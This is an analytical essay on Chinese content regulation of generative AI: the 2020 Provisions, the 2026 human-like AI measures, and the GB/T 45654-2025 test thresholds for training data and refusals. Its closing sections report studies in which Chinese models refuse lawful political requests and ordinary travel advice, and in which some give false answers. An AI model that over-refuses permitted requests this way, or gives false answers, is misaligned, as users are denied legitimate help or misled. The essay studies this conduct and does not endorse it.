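If a user asks a chatbot for a dirty joke and gets one that is vulgar but lawful, Article 9 of the generative AI measures makes the company that runs the chatbot responsible for the joke as its producer. Zhong Lun (2024), a Chinese law firm, applies the 2020 Provisions to ChatGPT and treats it as both a content producer and a platform. The platform label fits less well, because a reply that one person reads is hardly being spread.

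The user may also be a producer, because the Provisions cover anyone who makes content and the generative AI measures define users as people who use the services to generate it. If the user posts the joke on Weibo, the user is clearly a content producer and Weibo is the platform.

Vulgar content is negative information under Article 7 of the Provisions, so a chatbot company must take measures to prevent and resist it. A filter that blocks most requests for vulgar content would presumably be enough, and a single vulgar joke that gets past it is not in itself a breach. Article 14 of the generative AI measures does not apply, because the joke is lawful.

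The strictest duty comes from Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules, which requires a company that discovers the dirty joke to deal with it, keep a record, report it and take measures against the user. The older AI rules continue to apply alongside the newer ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company reading these rules together has a good reason to make its chatbot decline the request, even though regulators probably do not want a report on every such joke.

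### The Cybersecurity Law as a rival source

The main objection to the template claim is that the prohibitions in Article 4(1) may come from the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which had a clause in Article 12 on what people may not do online. That article is now Article 13 in CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), because the amendment added a new Article 3 on Party leadership. The amendment was the first since the law's enactment, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

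The table compares the prohibitions in condensed form.

| Subject | Cybersecurity Law, Article 13 | Generative AI measures, Article 4(1) | 2020 Provisions, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The political system | Inciting subversion of state power or overthrow of the socialist system | The same | Subversion of state power |
| The state's interests | Endangering national security, honour or interests | Endangering national security or interests; harming the national image | Endangering national security; harming national honour or interests |
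| Unity | Inciting separatism; damaging national unity | The same, plus damaging social stability | Damaging national unity |
| Terrorism and extremism | Advocating either | The same | Advocating either or inciting such acts |
| Ethnic relations | Advocating ethnic hatred or discrimination | The same | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination; damaging ethnic unity |
| Sex and violence | Violence, obscenity and pornography | The same | These, plus gambling, murder, terror and incitement to crime |
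| Falsehood | False information that disrupts economic or social order | Fake and harmful information | Rumours that disturb economic and social order |
| Constitutional principles, heroes and martyrs, religious policy and cults | Not in the list | Not in the list | Prohibited |

The objection is right about Article 4(1), which follows the Cybersecurity Law almost phrase by phrase and in the same order, except that the first two items are swapped. Both list overthrowing the socialist system and inciting separatism, which the Provisions don't mention in those words. Article 4(1) also omits the Provisions' item on heroes and martyrs, which someone drafting from the Provisions would probably have kept.

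This drafting is what one would expect from the hierarchy of Chinese law. Fang Yu (方禹, 2026), in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, calls the Cybersecurity Law the main higher-level law on which China's content rules are based. In the Chinese text, the first article of the 2020 Provisions also cites it, along with the National Security Law and the 2000 Measures. On illegal information, the generative AI measures therefore seem more likely to share a source with the Provisions than to derive from them.

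The objection does not apply to the rest of the evidence. The content clause of the Cybersecurity Law has no category for lawful but bad content, no definition of a content producer and no rule on what belongs on a home screen. Another article of the law promotes core socialist values, but only as a general aim of the state. The amended law's new Article 20, on AI, covers research, computing power, ethics and risk monitoring, but does not classify content. The treatment of lawful content is therefore the part that the AI rules could have taken only from the Provisions. It consists of the duties on negative information and the promotion of approved material in key positions.

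### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

The CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI interaction on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that offer no such interaction, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. The December 2025 draft did not require the interaction to be continuing.

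The draft also required training datasets to conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025). The final measures kept the reference to core socialist values but dropped the one to traditional culture. Article 11 requires training data to have lawful sources and to comply with laws, regulations and core socialist values.

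Elsewhere in the text, Article 8(1) gives the values more force than they had in 2023, when they only introduced the list of prohibitions. It forbids companies to generate content that goes against the values, and puts such content in the same list as terrorism, pornography and incitement to crime. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), a news summary, leaves this item out, as does the Chinese version. The prohibition could matter a good deal in practice because the twelve values are very broad. For example, an AI companion that advises its user to do as little work as possible arguably goes against "dedication".

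Most of the new duties, however, do not concern forbidden content. Companies may not aim to replace a user's social life or induce dependence (Article 10). If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, companies must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors (Article 14). They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18), and they may not obstruct users who want to leave (Article 19).

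In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2026) saw this shift in the draft, which they said moved "well beyond the early focus" on internet content controls towards a wider range of social risks. They expected the CAC to soften or drop a requirement that companies get users' consent before training models on their conversations. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. It also drops the draft's requirement, which they called striking, that a human take over the conversation when a user clearly brings up self-harm.

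The legal scholar Chen Zihan (陈姿含, 2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, explains why content rules could not prevent emotional dependence. They deal with finished outputs, which a company can block, delete or label, but dependence builds up over many mild conversations in which every message complies with the rules. If an AI companion tells a lonely man every night how much it missed him, a moderator checking each message separately would pass them all, because none is illegal or negative information. Article 8(5) addresses the harm these messages do together by banning excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence and damages real relationships.

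Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026), which compares the draft with laws in New York and California, puts more weight on values. Xin says the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China writes social values into the design of the system. The final text supports both Xin's reading and Carnegie's, since it regulates the relationship and also tightens the demand for approved values.

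The measures depend little on the 2020 categories. Article 8(4) comes closest. It bans showing minors content that may lead them into unsafe acts or bad habits, which the Provisions class as negative information. The measures do not use the terms "content producer", "negative information" or "positive energy".

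## How technical standards turn the categories into tests for AI models

China's AI rules forbid certain kinds of content without specifying how much of it a training dataset may contain or how often a model may produce it. Technical standards set those limits. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the standards for generative AI with research institutes and companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped draft the standard now in force, so some of the companies whose models are tested also helped write the tests.

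TC260's first draft took its definition of bad content directly from the 2020 Provisions, but the national standard finished a year and a half later contained no mention of the Provisions.

### How the definition changed

The first draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (October 2023), defines "illegal and negative information" (违法不良信息, "illegal and unhealthy" in the English translation) as the 11 illegal and 9 negative types in the 2020 Provisions. It borrows from the Provisions more openly than even the algorithm rules do.

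The draft also dropped the difference in strictness between the two categories. A company had to blacklist any source of training data if content from the two categories together made up more than 5% of it, and a clickbait headline counted toward that limit as much as a call to overthrow the state.

The draft's appendix has a separate list of 31 "safety risks". Companies would have had to check samples of their training data and their models' answers against this list, while using the 20 types to judge the websites the data came from.

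TC260 dealt with this in the final version of February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It keeps the definition but adds a note that such information "mainly" means information containing any of 29 of the 31 risks. The other two risks are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

Less than three months later, on 17 May 2024, TC260 published a draft that turned the document into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The draft keeps the note but drops the definition, as does the finished standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The reference list in the English translation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety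 Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), includes the 2023 generative AI measures but not the Provisions. None of these documents explains the change. The definition may have been removed simply because the 20 types were hardly needed once the note had pointed companies to the 29 risks.

The May 2024 draft also dropped an instruction that reflected the category of encouraged information. Under both earlier versions, companies were to check what users typed in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" (积极正向) content. That phrase does not appear in the Chinese text of the finished standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), including Appendix B on how to assess a service. The closest requirement is that services suitable for minors actively display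 content that is good for minors' physical and mental health. It does not apply to services that exclude minors, and it is not a remnant of the "positive" instruction, because the earlier versions contained both that instruction and a similar clause on minors.

### Where the nine negative types went

Appendix A of the 2025 standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups: eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures, one of accuracy and one of usefulness. The first group follows the prohibitions in Article 4(1) of the generative AI measures almost word for word. For testing purposes, a text therefore violates core socialist values if, for example, it incites subversion or promotes pornography. The group has no item for offences against dedication or friendship, which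 are two of those values.

The table compares the nine types of negative information with the appendix.

| Negative information in the 2020 Provisions | Nearest item in Appendix A |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated headlines | None |
| Hype about affairs and scandals | None, unless the gossip infringes someone's privacy or reputation |
| Improper comment on disasters | None, unless it counts as "false and harmful information" |
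| Sexual suggestion | None, unless it amounts to obscenity or pornography |
| Gore, horror and cruelty | Partial: promotion of violence, or harm to someone's physical or mental health |
| Incitement of discrimination between groups or regions | Clear: regional discrimination, plus the other items on discrimination |
| Vulgar and kitsch content | None |
| Content that may lead minors into unsafe acts or bad habits | Partial: harm to someone's physical or mental health |
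| Anything else with a bad effect on the online ecosystem | None |

Only discrimination has a clear counterpart in the standard, which covers it in more detail than the Provisions do, with separate items for age, occupation and health, among others. The catch-all at the end of the first group does not cover the missing types, because it is limited to other content that "laws and administrative regulations" prohibit, and the Provisions are a ministerial rule, which is neither.

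The appendix also omits some of the illegal information listed in the Provisions. For example, like Article 4(1), it has no separate item for insults to heroes and martyrs. The appendix is therefore a different list rather than a shortened copy of the one in the Provisions.

A company can't conclude much from the gaps, because the word "mainly" in the note allows for content outside the 29 risks. The pass rates, however, depend only on the 31 risks. An answer passes if it contains none of them, so a chatbot's vulgar but lawful joke would pass.

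### The tests and their legal force

These are the main tests in the 2025 standard.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collecting from it | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal and negative information |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% pass |
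| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 test questions for each check | At least 90% pass in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

Suppose a company trains a model on text alone, and its reviewers read 4,000 passages drawn at random. With a required pass rate of 96%, the dataset fails if more than 160 of those passages are bad. If exactly 4% of the whole dataset is bad, a sample will contain 160 bad passages on average, and the dataset will fail about half the time, so a careful company would aim well below 4%.

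The limit for sources is a little looser. A website on which 4.5% of passages are bad is acceptable as a source, but a dataset made up only of such websites would probably fail the manual check unless the company cleaned it first. The standard requires companies to filter all training data before use.

For filtering and screening, companies build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, and the company decides how to find the rest. The bank of questions for testing answers has at least 2,000 entries and covers all 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions each on subversion and regional discrimination, but only 20 each on copyright and privacy.

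The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it does not in itself break the law, but companies have strong reasons to comply. The generative AI measures require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and filing before launch, and the standard's introduction lists supporting the filing process among its purposes. TC260-003 was more explicit, directing companies to submit an assessment based on its tests when they filed. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to CEIAS, a European think tank that studies Asia.

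On paper, the tests have become less strict. In TC260-003, the pass rates for training data and the refusal rates were firm requirements. In the 2025 standard, only the 5% limit for sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text. The other figures are in Appendix B, which is "for reference". TC260-003 also told companies to act against users, for instance by suspending service, after three illegal or negative inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own thresholds.

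Enforcement is harder to judge. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable in an industry where competition is fierce and new models appear often. But there is some evidence of active supervision. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. It also quotes the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, in which the CAC credits the company 360, among others, with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Appendix A covers both kinds of content.

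### Questions a model must not refuse

The last test in the table prevents a company from having its model refuse every political question, which would be the simplest way to avoid forbidden answers. The company must build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 on each listed subject. The subjects include China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history, and heroes and martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse at most 15 out of 300 questions.

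A model that declines to answer a question about how China chooses its president uses up one of its 15 permitted refusals. If it calls the vote a formality, it risks failing under another item in Appendix A, harm to the national image. Describing the constitutional procedure avoids both problems. The standard does not require praise of the system, but the two tests together make the official account the safest answer. This probably achieves part of what the deleted instruction on "positive" content was meant to do.

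One weakness of the test is that companies write the questions themselves. A company could fill the history section with questions about the Tang dynasty, though an assessor might object. Specialised models also get an exemption. The maker of a medical chatbot may leave irrelevant subjects, such as Chinese history, out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but oddly must then cover them in the bank of questions it should refuse.

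### What studies of Chinese models show

To measure how often models refuse, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

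Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models.

Models that often refuse these questions could still pass the official tests, because many of the questions presumably belong in the bank that a model should refuse. But DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and the other bank is meant to catch that kind of overcaution.

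In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more tightly controlled design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, with versions set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the fictional place. In Chinese, the gap between China and abroad was much smaller, partly because the models more often deflected, for example by pointing the user to official channels.

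The same experiment compared requests to express an opinion with requests to organise people. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to voice support for the government and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in its support. The 2020 categories do not explain this pattern well, because peaceful mobilisation in favour of the government is not listed as illegal or negative information, and some of it would arguably count as encouraged. It seems more likely that the companies fear any kind of collective action.

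Neither study can isolate the effect of the 2020 Provisions, and neither was meant to. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that regulation of any kind caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predates the generative AI measures, refused least, which could be an effect of those measures but could also be due to its academic origins. Liu and colleagues hold the request constant, so general caution cannot explain their results, but they cannot tell why a model reacts to the word "Beijing". American models, whose makers the CAC does not regulate, also reacted to it, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

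Training data is a rival explanation, especially for slanted answers. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, without any Chinese content rule making them do so. Chinese models also do not all lean the same way. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models with an international focus differed from those with a domestic one.

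Both studies of refusals test political content, where the Provisions overlap with other laws and with any private instructions officials give companies. To isolate the Provisions' influence, a study would have to test lawful content instead, by asking Chinese and foreign models for clickbait headlines, celebrity gossip and vulgar jokes and comparing how often they refuse.
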